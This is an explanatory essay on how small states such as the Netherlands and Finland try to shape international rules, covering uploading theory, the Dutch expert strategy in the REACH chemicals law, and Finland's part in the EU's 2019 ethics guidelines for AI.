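# How small, early-moving states shape international AI rules

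## What uploading means and how to tell whether it happened

Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, was chairing Finland's national AI programme when the European Commission, the EU's executive body, set up a group of 52 AI experts in 2018. He also chaired that group.

Finland has about 5.6 million people, a little over one per cent of the EU's population, and its market is too small for foreign firms to rebuild their products around Finnish rules. A Finn chaired the work on the EU's first common text on AI ethics, which gave Finland a rare chance to shape what much larger countries would work from. It is harder than it looks to establish whether he brought Finland's ideas into the text, and the same difficulty arises wherever a small state claims to have shaped international AI rules.

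Governments began to publish national AI strategies in 2017, and international organisations soon followed. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) draws on an inventory that lists 154 AI governance initiatives by national authorities and 166 by international organisations between 2015 and 2021. The international ones pulled ahead in 2020. Most international AI texts are soft law, meaning principles, guides and codes that governments agree on but no court enforces. EU legislation is the main exception. Lawyers usually reserve the word "supranational" for the EU, whose law binds its members directly. The word can also be used more loosely, which makes cases easier to compare, to cover what governments agree in the OECD (38 mostly rich democracies), the G7 (seven large advanced economies) and ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states).

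### Uploading and downloading

The terms "uploading" and "downloading" come from studies of how the EU and its member states change each other. *Member State Responses to Europeanization* (Börzel 2002) says that a government uploads when it gets its own policy adopted at the European level, and downloads when it changes national policy to fit what the European level has decided. Both terms apply easily to the OECD, the G7 or ASEAN. A state can upload a concept, a definition or a passage of text as well as a whole policy.

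Börzel argues that governments upload their policies mainly to limit how much they must change at home. A common rule that resembles the national one requires little adaptation, whereas an unfamiliar rule can require new laws, new procedures and perhaps a new agency. Börzel (2003), in *How the European Union interacts with its member states*, gave two further reasons. A country with strict standards wants its competitors' firms to carry the same burden as its own, while a country with loose standards gains from a loose common rule, which opens markets to its cheaper producers. Governments also can't solve some problems alone, such as pollution or organised crime, so a national policy only works once other countries have it too.

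Her evidence came from environmental law, where the countries that wanted to upload had extensive regulations to protect. In 2018, hardly any state had an AI statute or an AI inspectorate, and a strategy paper is easy to rewrite, so avoiding the cost of adapting to EU rules can't explain much of the early activity on AI. The wish for a level market, or for a say in a problem that crosses borders, probably explains more. The cost of adapting became more important once the EU turned to binding law.

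A state that wants to upload its policies also needs the capacity to do so. In Börzel's account, the northern members (Denmark, the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden, Finland and Austria) had the money, staff, expertise and coordination to get their environmental standards into EU law, and Greece, Spain, Portugal and Italy did not. The southern states then had to change the most, so the governments with the least capacity faced the highest costs.

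Börzel sorted what governments do into three strategies. Pace-setting means pushing one's own policy at the European level. Foot-dragging means blocking or delaying a costly policy, either to stop it or to get compensation. Fence-sitting means doing neither consistently and making tactical deals with both camps. Governments move between these strategies. Maris and Flouros (2021), in *The Green Deal, National Energy and Climate Plans in Europe*, applied the scheme to the ten-year energy plans that EU members had to file, and found that some former foot-draggers had become fence-sitters, while some former fence-sitters had become pace-setters or foot-draggers. A state that wants lighter rules and gets them into the common text has also uploaded its policy, although uploading is easiest to picture as pace-setting by a country with strict rules.

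Research on international norms describes a similar process centred on individuals. *Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) uses the term "norm entrepreneur" for someone who has a strong idea of how states ought to behave and tries to persuade them. One of its examples is Henry Dunant, the Genevan banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. A norm entrepreneur needs an organisation to work from and a critical mass of states, which in past cases has rarely been less than about a third of them. Once that many have adopted the norm, others follow quickly even without pressure at home. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, and then about forty-eight more adopted it within twenty years. Early adopters need not be great powers. New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted women's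 suffrage first, ten to twenty years before the United States and Britain. Some states are still critical, because the norm achieves little without them. A ban on land mines, for example, gains more from the support of a country that makes them than from one that never did.

### Which states count as small

Scholars have never agreed on a definition of a small state. In *Small States in EU Policy-Making*, Högenauer and Mišík (2024) group existing definitions by whether they depend on how a state sees itself, on a fixed quantity such as population, or on a comparison with the state it is negotiating with. Their book concentrates on EU members with fewer than 7 million inhabitants, which make up the smaller half of the Union. Finland falls below that line, as would Singapore, with about 6 million people, if it were in the EU. The Netherlands, with 18 million, is above the line but could still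 count as small in comparison with Germany, which has more than four times as many people.

In international rule-making, a state's size relative to others matters more than its population, so a "small state" is best defined as one that cannot set international rules by market size or power alone. Liefferink and Wurzel (2016), in *Environmental leaders and pioneers*, call leadership based on such power structural leadership and illustrate it with Germany in the 1980s. Germany had the largest car industry and car market in the EU, and it used them to get catalytic converters and unleaded petrol into EU law despite fierce initial opposition from France, Italy and the UK. Liefferink and Wurzel judge that a country like Denmark with the same ambitions would have failed or needed far longer. Denmark still had an outsized effect on EU environmental policy, mainly through negotiating skill and ideas,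 which they call entrepreneurial and cognitive leadership.

By that standard Canada, with some 41 million people, and the UK, with nearly 70 million, are small only beside the United States, China and the EU as a whole. Both have seats in the G7, large diplomatic services and well-known AI laboratories, which makes them useful as upper bounds. If Canada or the UK tried a channel and gained little, a state of six million should not expect more from it. But a British success doesn't show that Finland or Singapore could do the same, because it may rest on resources they lack.

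### Who holds the pen

Much depends on who writes the first draft, because later negotiators mostly just amend it. In the EU, with few exceptions, only the Commission can propose a law. Its officials draft the text, usually after consulting expert groups, governments and the public. The proposal then goes to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Each can amend it, and both must agree on the same text. In the Council, most laws need the votes of 55 per cent of the member states, together representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so a handful of small states can pass or block little by themselves. They have a better chance of shaping a law earlier in the process. Liefferink and Wurzel trace much of Denmark's influence to the first, informal phases, before any vote.

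The AI Act of 2024 went through this procedure. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as the first legally binding international regulation of AI. The Act sets duties by level of risk. It bans a few practices, including social scoring, which means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them worse for it in unrelated settings. Systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring or policing count as high-risk, and their providers must manage risks, check their data, document the system and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes carry transparency duties, and most other AI software carries no duties. The Act sets separate duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, as large language models do. These makers must document their models and publish a summary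 of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act is a regulation, so it applies directly. If it had been a directive, each of the 27 national parliaments would have written its own version, with some room to soften what it disliked. Because a regulation doesn't give governments that later chance to change the rules, they have more reason to get their preferences into the text at the start.

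The OECD works by consensus. A committee of government delegates prepares a Recommendation, which is not legally binding, with help from OECD staff, sometimes starting from an expert group's draft. The OECD Council adopts it only if no member objects. This gives a small member the same formal veto as the United States. A member can use its veto to get text removed, but getting text added still depends on being close to the drafting.

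The G7 has no founding treaty and no permanent staff. Its presidency rotates among members every year, and the country that holds it prepares drafts, which officials from the other members negotiate until all accept. Canada and the UK therefore get turns at preparing drafts, while Finland and Singapore, as non-members, never do. ASEAN, like the OECD, decides by consensus. Officials prepare a guide, often with one member state leading the work, and ministers endorse it. The guide remains voluntary for every member.

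Companies, researchers and campaigners take part in many of these soft-law processes, sometimes in large numbers, but Natorski concludes that governments keep the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiation and what happens afterwards. An expert group's draft is only an input, so anyone checking whether a national idea made it into the result has to look in the text that governments adopted.

### Three channels

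A state that cannot rely on its market has three main ways of getting near the draft: people, early texts and summits.

The most direct route is a dual-hatted expert, a person who holds a national policy role and a drafting or chairing role in an international body, at once or in close succession. Ala-Pietilä is one. Wonki Min is another. The OECD's list of participants in its expert group on AI shows him as the group's chair, a vice-minister in South Korea's science ministry and the chair of the OECD's committee on digital economy policy. Such a person knows the national text, thinks in its categories and, as chair or drafter, has a large say in which headings the group starts from. A less visible route is the seconded national expert, an official whom a government lends to the Commission. The home government keeps paying the official's salary, but the Commission gives the instructions.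 The Netherlands pursued an expert strategy of this sort over EU chemicals law.

This channel is hard to interpret, though, because people bring more than their nationality to a meeting. The European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) presented the 52 experts as representatives of academia, business and civil society. The OECD's speaker profile *Pekka Ala-Pietilä* lists two decades at Nokia and a long stint on the supervisory board of the German software company SAP. Finnemore and Sikkink stress that professions train their members to value certain things, whatever country they come from. An engineer or a company director may bring an industry's ideas to the meeting, and those ideas may have entered the national policy the same way.

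Officials who have to write something new look for an existing document to start from, and if only two or three states have written policies, their definitions and headings may well end up in the draft. Timing matters because, as Liefferink and Wurzel point out, new ideas need time to displace settled views and can hardly do so in the middle of a fast negotiation. They also distinguish pioneers, states that go ahead at home without caring who follows, from pushers, which go ahead and then try to bring others along. Others may copy a pioneer's text without any effort on the pioneer's part. The policy then spreads, but a government that hopes to achieve the same result learns little about how to do it.

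The host of a summit picks the subject, the guest list and the wording of the first draft. The nearest equivalent in the EU is the presidency of the Council, which passes to another member every six months, and the research on it is mixed. Högenauer and Mišík report the objection that business already under way fills most of a presidency's agenda, but they also report that Estonia made digitalisation its main theme, worked it into its other priorities and did well. A government that calls its own summit has the advantage of starting without an inherited agenda, but it has no power over what its guests do after they sign a declaration.

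### Five tests

A resemblance between a national text and a later international one does little to prove uploading, because governments that face similar problems can arrive at similar policies independently. Wolman (2009), in a paper on how policies spread between governments, counts a case as policy transfer only if the adopting government knew something about the earlier policy. Börzel similarly argued that, in research on downloading, anyone who claims the EU changed a country should ask what would have happened otherwise and test other explanations, most obviously globalisation. Applying the same requirements to uploading gives five tests.

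1. Priority: the national text came first. Dates need care. Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment published *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (2019), the final report of the national AI programme, in June 2019, two months after the EU's ethics guidelines, so only the programme's earlier papers can count as a source for them.
2. Match: the later text resembles the national one in wording or structure. An unusual definition or an odd order of headings is worth far more than a shared commitment to fairness.
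3. Carrier: a named person or document took the idea from one text to the other. A seat in the drafting group is a start. A citation, a set of minutes or a draft with the state's comments on it is better.
4. Rivals: no other source explains the match as well. By 2021 an OECD database held more than 700 national AI policy initiatives from 60 countries and territories, as Tallberg and colleagues note, so for later texts there is nearly always another candidate.
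5. Difference: the result would probably have been different without that state. Nobody can rerun a negotiation, so the evidence has to come from drafts that predate the state's involvement, from what other governments wanted, and from participants with no reason to flatter the state in question.

In AI, the search for rivals and the question of difference matter most, because the field has a common vocabulary. Natorski cites a 2019 comparison of AI ethics guidelines that identified five core principles (transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy), which different authors interpreted quite differently. Two drafting teams that never met could easily both write "transparency" and "fairness".

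Suppose that in 2017 an association of engineers says AI should be transparent, fair and under human control. In March 2018 Norland, a country of four million, publishes an AI strategy with the same three principles in the same order, citing the association in a footnote. In 2020 a regional organisation adopts guidelines that also list them in that order. Norland had an official in the drafting group, and its ministers begin to describe the guidelines as a national export. But a researcher who goes through the files finds that the guidelines would have been the same without Norland, because the organisation's first outline already contained all three principles, cited the association, and was written two months before the official was appointed.

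The example changes if Norland's strategy also told every city to publish a register of the algorithms it uses, an idea that appears in no other text of the time. The first outline has no such register, but the second draft has one, in a paragraph that Norland's official submitted, and it remains in the final guidelines. The register is then an upload, although the three principles still did not come from Norland.

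## The Netherlands and the EU chemicals law

The best-documented attempt by a smaller state to shape EU law through experts concerns chemicals. Governments and the European Parliament agreed on REACH, the EU regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, in December 2006, after almost ten years of preparation. Under the earlier rules, firms could keep selling most substances that had been on the market before September 1981 with little or no safety data, and public authorities had to work out the risks. REACH, which covers more than 30,000 substances, made the companies that make or import chemicals responsible for assessing those risks.

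The Netherlands held about 3 per cent of the votes in the Council at the time. It also had a large chemical industry and some well-regarded specialists on chemical risk in its environment ministry and its public health institute (RIVM). In 1999 the ministry began a national reform, the Strategy on Management of Substances (SOMS, from its Dutch initials). Industry would be responsible for the safety of its products under a general duty of care, and a "quick scan" would sort substances by hazard so that the most hazardous could be dealt with first. A similar European law would have spared the Dutch a second overhaul, which is the motive Börzel describes for uploading.

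The ministry commissioned the two fullest accounts of what happened next. *Food for Thought* (van Keulen, van den Berge and Rood, 2008), an evaluation by the Clingendael Institute in The Hague, draws on official documents and 25 interviews with people from government, industry, the Commission and the Parliament. *Knowledge is power* (Haverland, 2008) examines the role of Dutch experts through internal papers and 19 interviews. The Clingendael evaluation was done for the ministry's chemicals directorate, which had run the Dutch campaign, and Haverland's listed respondents include nobody from another national government, so both studies probably lean towards the Dutch view, though they also report plenty of failures. *How leader states influence EU policy-making* (Haverland, 2009), a peer-reviewed article on the same case, calls the approach the expert strategy, in which a state mobilises officials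 and related experts with deep knowledge of a subject to advance its interests in EU policy.

### How the Dutch went about it

The groundwork began years before SOMS. In the 1990s the Commission had few chemicals specialists, so it asked member states to develop the tools for applying its legislation. The Dutch ministry and RIVM designed a system for deciding which old substances to assess first. They wrote the environmental half of the technical guidance on assessing risks, while British experts wrote the half on human health. They also built risk assessment software, which they later turned into an EU-wide system at the Commission's request. When the Commission drafted REACH, it based much of the technical annexes on this material.

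The Dutch also helped to put a new law on the agenda. In 1997 the ministry held two workshops on why the existing rules were working so slowly. Germany had asked the Netherlands to raise the problem because it worried about using its power too forcefully. EU environment ministers took up the subject in Chester the following spring. Two insiders told Haverland that this would have happened much later without the Dutch, but both had worked for the Dutch ministry before moving to the Commission.

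From February 2001 to December 2003, the ministry lent its leading chemicals expert part-time to the Commission team drafting REACH. Van Keulen and colleagues found that the arrangement came more from personal interest than from strategy. Some people in the ministry objected to losing him when the benefit was uncertain. The Commission generally avoided part-time secondments because of the conflict of interest, but made an exception because of his reputation. He worked on the annexes that set out what data firms must supply, and tidied up definitions and cross-references throughout the text. At the ministry, he also helped write the Dutch government's response to the same draft.

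He arrived too late to work on the Commission's White Paper of February 2001, a policy outline that comes before a legislative proposal. The White Paper fixed the main lines of the new system, and he told Haverland that he regretted having had no part in it.

Meanwhile, the ministry kept putting its views to other governments in writing. It translated the SOMS strategy into English and sent it to ministers in every member state. In 2002 it notified the Commission of a draft Dutch decree on registering chemicals. France and the European chemical industry objected, and the Commission ordered the Dutch to wait, but the ministry did not withdraw the draft, to show that it was serious. In February 2004, five months before the Netherlands took over the Council presidency, the ministry circulated a position paper with its detailed wishes, knowing that it would have to be more neutral during the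 presidency. More recently, ahead of a planned revision of REACH, the Dutch government again set out its views before the Commission had published a proposal, this time with much more emphasis on the troubles of European industry.

During their presidency, from July to December 2004, the Dutch took the other governments through the proposal article by article. They kept a running document of who wanted which change and left out amendments with very few supporters. The formerly seconded expert deputised for the Dutch representative and often found wording that met another country's wish without upsetting the rest of the text. Luxembourg, which held the next presidency, borrowed him. Some of van Keulen and colleagues' interviewees thought the Dutch had been too neutral and had missed chances to push their own interests.

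The Netherlands also stopped insisting on its own policy, the quick scan, after talks in other capitals in 2003 showed that several governments disliked it. The Dutch said they would accept any method with a similar outcome.

### What the law took over

Van Keulen and colleagues compared the main Dutch aims with the final text:

| Dutch aim | Result in REACH |
|---|---|
| A general duty of care for industry | No enforceable rule; a mention in the preamble, after an amendment by the Parliament |
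| Compulsory sharing of animal-test data | Adopted, on a British and Hungarian proposal |
| Responsibility along the supply chain | Partly adopted |
| Public access to information | Partly adopted |
| Priority for the most hazardous substances | Quick scan rejected; earlier registration of some long-lasting substances that build up in living things adopted, on a Dutch proposal |
| Workable administration | Stronger central agency adopted, on a French proposal; less red tape at the agency not adopted |
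| Lower costs for industry | Adopted |
| Attention to effects outside the EU | Partly adopted, after a Dutch proposal |

Van Keulen and colleagues called the campaign a success because the law reflects many Dutch concerns, but they admitted that nobody can say with certainty how much the Dutch contributed to the outcome. Their own comparison gives good reason for caution, since two of the successes came from proposals by other countries. Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder also wanted lower costs, and wrote to the Commission's president about the burden on industry in September 2003. They led the three largest member states, so costs could have been cut without Dutch pressure. Cutting costs also became a central Dutch aim only during the negotiations, so part of the apparent success comes from the Dutch changing their goals.

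Haverland also openly acknowledged this problem. He followed documents and people from stage to stage rather than estimating what REACH would have looked like without the Dutch, and concluded that the Netherlands had more influence than its 3 per cent of the votes would suggest. That seems right, but his evidence also shows how easily an expert's gains can disappear. In May 2003 the Commission put its draft online for comment. Thanks to the Dutch expert, the draft included a general duty of care and a plan to register polymers, the large group of substances that includes plastics. It also included the general principle of supply-chain responsibility that the Dutch wanted. The Commission received more than 6,400 responses. Governments whose legal systems had no general duty of care objected to that provision, and the polymer industry protested. By October the Commission had dropped the duty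 of care and the polymer plan, and had broken up the supply-chain principle into specific obligations.

Dutch proposals on small technical points fared better. For substances made in quantities of 1 to 10 tonnes a year, RIVM's experts secured a requirement for environmental tests on water fleas and algae. They knew from their seconded colleague that the Commission was very sensitive about tests on vertebrates, so they asked for tests it could accept.

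Swedish influence is also a strong rival explanation for the main design of REACH. In *Taking Advantage of Institutional Possibilities and Network Opportunities*, a thesis on Swedish strategy in the EU, Broman (2008) notes that the environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, and the head of the chemicals unit in her department were both Swedish. Swedish specialists sat in the Commission's working groups, and the White Paper resembled Swedish law. The Dutch, by contrast, were openly disappointed with the White Paper, and their cabinet adopted SOMS a month after it appeared. Sweden was also arguing for moving the burden of proof to industry, a central idea of SOMS.

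Each study looked mainly at one country and found that it mattered. Researchers also disagree on which countries were behind the 1998 initiative. Broman lists Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands, Germany and the UK, whereas van Keulen and colleagues list Austria, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands. On this evidence, the general principles of REACH probably owe more to Sweden and its allies than to SOMS. The case for Dutch influence is much stronger for the annexes, where specific documents by Dutch experts contributed to the text. The annexes matter a good deal because they set out what companies have to do.

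### Whom a seconded expert serves

The expert strategy depends on seconded experts remaining useful to their home government, even though they must act solely in the Commission's interest.

*The New Eurocrats* (2008), a study of Dutch civil servants who deal with the EU, tested this with a survey of 90 Dutch seconded experts: 46 of the 62 then serving, and 44 who had served between 2001 and 2005. The question concerns a sizeable group, since the Commission then had 1,077 seconded experts from all countries, equal to 9.7 per cent of its policy officials.

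Serving experts had frequent contact with home. Fifty-three per cent drew on their Dutch network once a week, and the same share sent written information to their home organisation every month. Among former experts, only 18 per cent said that old colleagues had approached them weekly, and about half thought their organisation had shown too little interest in what they could offer. Contact may have increased over time, but former experts who came back to a disappointing job may also remember it more negatively.

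Influence is harder to measure, so the study relies on 28 longer interviews in which experts described their own effect. They said the Dutch government gave them no direct instructions. Several believed they influenced drafts simply by approaching problems as a Dutch official would, and that the general spirit of a first draft tends to survive later changes. One said an early warning gives colleagues at home time to find allies, write amendments or even prepare "sabotage strategies". Another said an expert who sounds like a national representative loses authority in the Commission.

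The benefits faded quickly after the secondment. Only 27 of 43 former experts still worked for the organisation that had sent them. About a quarter used their Commission network at least once a month, and 17.5 per cent never used it, although their secondments had ended an average of only two years earlier. Most had returned at the same rank. The agriculture ministry, which had a more consistent policy for returning experts, had kept seven of its eight.

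Trondal (2006) conducted his own survey and interviews and reached a rather different conclusion. He found that seconded experts behave mostly as members of their Commission department, as specialists in their field and as servants of the Commission as a whole. The Commission's organisation shaped their decisions more than the administration they came from. He therefore rejected an old suspicion that they are Trojan horses for their governments. *The New Eurocrats* points out that his respondents were mainly Swedes and Norwegians. Norway isn't an EU member, so its officials have no minister in the Council to help.

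The two findings can be reconciled, because staying in contact with the home state does not necessarily make an official loyal to it. An official can call The Hague every week and still decide a question the way the rest of the unit would. The home state fairly reliably gets early information and a sense of what will work in Brussels. It gets its own ideas into the text less often, and mainly when the Commission also finds them useful.

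The REACH expert fits this description. Haverland found no sign that he ever worked against Dutch policy, but the Commission trusted him and other delegations asked him for help. Haverland argues that this was possible because the Dutch wanted things such as a consistent, workable law, which an expert could defend without appearing to favour anyone. This also means that the case never really tested his loyalty. If the government had asked for exemptions for Dutch companies, he would probably have lost his authority. Dutch experts also did not always push for the same things. The seconded official wrote flexible criteria for excusing firms from standard tests, which other specialists mocked as the "happy waving annex", and experts from RIVM later helped to tighten the data requirements.

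The same reasoning applies to any expert who holds two roles, including one who chairs an international drafting group. Chairs need the trust of the other members, so they can bring in ideas from home that the others find helpful but will struggle to win support for ideas that benefit only their own country. A resemblance between the two texts is therefore weak evidence of whom the chair was serving. An idea that few others wanted, but that stayed in the text because the chair defended it, would be stronger evidence.

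### When the strategy is likely to work

Haverland and Liefferink (2012), in *Member State interest articulation in the Commission phase*, argue that a government needs three resources to influence the Commission before it makes a proposal: scientific expertise, practical experience with the rules, and support from the groups the rules will affect. The Dutch had ample expertise and experience. Their support at home was patchier, because environmental groups walked out of the SOMS talks in 2000 and industry fell out with the ministry over the draft decree of 2002.

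Haverland expects the strategy to work best on technically difficult issues that attract little political attention. REACH was technically difficult, but it was also one of the most heavily lobbied laws in EU history, and interest groups read even the annexes closely. The Dutch did best where the Commission lacked knowledge and the stakes for any one country or industry were modest.

Timing and allies mattered as much as expertise. The Dutch, alongside other governments, played a large part in starting the reform, but they played little part in the White Paper, when they had nobody on the Commission's drafting team. They also paid too little attention to the Parliament, whose members tabled 1,039 amendments at the first reading. The environment ministry concentrated on the Council, and van Keulen and colleagues warned that the Parliament could have undone what Dutch negotiators had won there.

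Some of the conditions came about by luck. The ministry happened to employ an official whom nearly everyone trusted, the Commission accepted him part-time, and the Dutch presidency fell in the middle of the negotiations.

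## Finland and the EU ethics guidelines for AI

Finland's timing on AI ethics was better than the Netherlands' on REACH, because Ala-Pietilä, the chair of Finland's AI programme, took charge of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI before the group had written anything. If a well-placed expert is enough to upload a national policy to the EU level, the ethics guidelines that the group published in April 2019 should reflect Finland's policy.

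### From the Finnish programme to the guidelines

Mika Lintilä, the minister of economic affairs, launched Finland's AI programme in May 2017 to make the country a leader in applying AI. The programme's first report, in October, proposed eight key actions on matters such as business competitiveness, data, skills and public services, but none on ethics. According to the final report of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, the programme later added work on ethics, security and the future of jobs.

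The EU began its own work in the spring of 2018. On 10 April, 24 member states and Norway signed a declaration of cooperation on AI (Stix, 2021). On 25 April the Commission published its first AI strategy paper, the Communication on AI, which promised an ethical and legal framework. In June it appointed the 52 experts, with Ala-Pietilä as chair. The Finnish programme published a report on work in the age of AI the same month, and ethics was one of its four themes.

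In October 2018 Lintilä hosted the AI Forum, a ministerial conference that brought political leaders from 22 countries to Finland. His co-hosts were two European commissioners, Mariya Gabriel and Jyrki Katainen, a former Finnish prime minister. That month the programme's ethics sub-group also challenged Finnish companies to write their own ethical principles, and more than 66 companies and other organisations signed up.

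The expert group published a draft of its guidelines in December and took comments until 1 February 2019. In January the Finnish programme held a workshop on the draft in Helsinki. The timing was good, because the group then revised the text at three meetings in February and March, according to a timeline that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, showed at the European Parliament (Metzinger 2019). The final guidelines came out on 8 April. Finland held the Council presidency from 1 July until the end of the year.

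Finland meant to influence the EU. Key action 8 in the ministry's final report recommends influencing the EU's strategic priorities in digitalisation and AI, and making the digital economy a main theme of the presidency. Key action 10 recommends that Finland spread good practice abroad and lead discussions of ethics. But the report is Finland's own account, with a preface signed by Ala-Pietilä, and the achievements listed under these headings mostly concern visibility. Finland had been "visible in the lead" of the expert group, and the AI Forum had brought more visibility. Neither key action identifies a passage in the guidelines that Finland supplied. The workshop participants gave the draft "encouraging feedback", and the ministry mentions no changes they requested.

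Finland's Council presidency began three months after the guidelines were finished and ended more than a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Finland therefore had no AI legislation to take through the Council article by article, whereas the Dutch had REACH.

### How much the texts have in common

The guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The Finnish material closest to the guidelines is in the ministry's final report and in a country report that summarises Finnish policy from 2017 to 2019, published in the European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

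| Requirement in the EU guidelines | Closest Finnish material |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A general aim of "human-centred" AI; citizens who can assess AI for themselves |
| Technical robustness and safety | Reliability, a named principle |
| Privacy and data governance | MyData, an approach that gives people control of their own data; a government report on information policy (December 2018) |
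| Transparency | Transparency, a named principle |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Equality of citizens, as a general concern |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Well-being and growth; the environment is not a named principle |
| Accountability | Accountability, a named principle, with clearly defined responsibilities |

Finland's three named principles all have counterparts among the seven requirements, but they are also among the most common in the field, and many other organisations were publishing similar lists. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an inventory of ethics guidelines from around the world, includes texts from two Finnish companies, the software firm Tieto and the financial group OP, as well as from Microsoft, Smart Dubai and many others.

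The more distinctive Finnish ideas did not become requirements. These include a free online AI course for the whole population, a national ethics council for technology, the AuroraAI network for public services, and MyData. The guidelines contain material that the Finnish programme lacked, above all a long list of questions that an organisation can use to check an AI system against each requirement.

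The Finnish ministry argued that ethics produces growth, because clear rules make people trust a technology and make business more predictable. The expert group similarly presented trustworthiness as a way for Europe to compete. After publishing the guidelines, the Commission invited organisations to try out the list of questions voluntarily and report back, which resembled the Finnish challenge to companies six months earlier. Ala-Pietilä may have had the challenge in mind, but no document links the two, and voluntary trials are a common way to introduce a non-binding text.

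### Other possible sources

The general idea of an ethical code for AI reached the EU before Finland had a programme. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) describes a European Parliament resolution of February 2017 that asked the Commission for guiding ethical principles on robotics and included a proposed code of conduct for engineers. Lintilä launched the Finnish programme three months later.

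In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a standing panel that advises the Commission, published a statement on AI with nine principles. These included autonomy, justice, accountability, safety, privacy and sustainability, so the statement covers more of the seven requirements than the Finnish material does. In its Communication of April 2018, the Commission then ordered ethics guidelines by the end of the year. It asked for a text that built on the panel's work and covered subjects including fairness, safety and transparency. The Commission published the Communication two months before it appointed Ala-Pietilä, just as the first outline in the Norland example came before the national expert.

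France is another candidate. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, delivered a report on AI strategy to the French government in March 2018, with chapters on ethics and the environmental impact of computing. Even the Finnish ministry noted that France had made ethics a top priority of its national programme. In August 2018, French President Emmanuel Macron and Finnish Prime Minister Juha Sipilä signed a joint statement in Helsinki urging EU members to take a more systematic approach to AI and respond to citizens' ethical concerns.

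Metzinger's slides show that the expert group split into two working groups, and that Nozha Boujemaa, a computer scientist from the French research institute Inria, chaired the one responsible for the guidelines. Barry O'Sullivan, an Irish computer scientist, chaired the one on policy and investment. If Ala-Pietilä's nationality is treated as evidence of Finnish influence, Boujemaa's must be treated as evidence of French influence, and she was closer to the drafting than he was.

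The best-documented transfer of ideas into the guidelines came from AI4People, a forum whose scientific committee was led by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, and not from a state. In November 2018 AI4People proposed five principles for AI: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and "explicability". The first four come from medical ethics, while the fifth is an unusual word for making AI understandable and holding someone responsible for it. The expert group's draft of December 2018 had the same five, and the final version kept four of them, including explicability. Floridi was also a member of the expert group. Together, the earlier text, the shared unusual term and Floridi's work on both documents are much stronger evidence of influence than anything in the Finnish material.

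Many of these texts also influenced each other. Ulnicane (2022) notes in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal…* that so many governments and organisations published AI documents at around the same time that they learned from one another and partly converged. The expert group's 51 other members also brought their own sources. By Metzinger's count, 23 of the 52 members came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society.

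### The red lines and the chair

Metzinger, who teaches at the University of Mainz, has given the most detailed account of how the text changed. *No red lines* reports that the group first asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. The two held several workshops and drew up a list that included scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, AI systems that operate in disguise, and research on autonomous weapons. Industry members then pushed to remove the term. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". It includes only concerns and tensions that developers should weigh and document.

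A section on long-term risks was also cut. In it, Metzinger and others had warned that AI systems might one day become intelligent enough to act independently or to develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger thought this very unlikely but did not want to ignore it. The opposition in this case came from academics. Floridi and Virginia Dignum, a specialist in AI ethics, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Only a footnote remained, recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others considered them unrealistic. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, says that he had worked with Metzinger on some passages towards the end, and that none of them survived.

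The chair, Ala-Pietilä, has only a small part in this account. In the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, Metzinger recalled that Ala-Pietilä had gently asked him whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Industry representatives and other members who wanted a more positive text later demanded that "red lines" be deleted altogether. Klöver and Fanta mention the chair only because he sat on the board of SAP, which also had an employee in the group and belonged to DigitalEurope, a lobby association with its own seat. Molavi (2019) also counts three links to SAP.

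The chair's request has at least three possible explanations. A chair who needs 52 people to agree has good reason to drop a phrase that many of them reject. The request also fits the outlook of the Finnish programme, which wanted companies to regulate themselves and did not want people to see ethics only as a limit. Finally, it fits the interests of a software company. The first explanation seems the most likely, because it requires no special motive, and Metzinger blamed industry rather than Finland. Even if the second is correct, Finland would have helped remove something from the guidelines that industry was already pressing to remove.

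Metzinger called the whole process "ethics washing", by which he meant holding ethical debates to delay or replace binding rules. In extracts from his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague. He also calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because, he argues, only people can be trustworthy. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that Floridi and many of the other experts had extensive funding ties to large technology companies.

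Other members defended the guidelines. Renda (2019), in *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence*, called them extremely ambitious and stressed that organisations would test the principles in practice for the first time. More than 450 organisations had registered for the trial by the time Molavi wrote. In a statement published by DIGITALEUROPE (2019), a co-rapporteur said that the members had worked hard to find consensus and that companies and governments needed concrete, pragmatic guidance. The association's head declined to answer Klöver and Fanta's questions about the red lines. Metzinger himself considered the guidelines the best of their kind in the world, better than anything from the United States or China.

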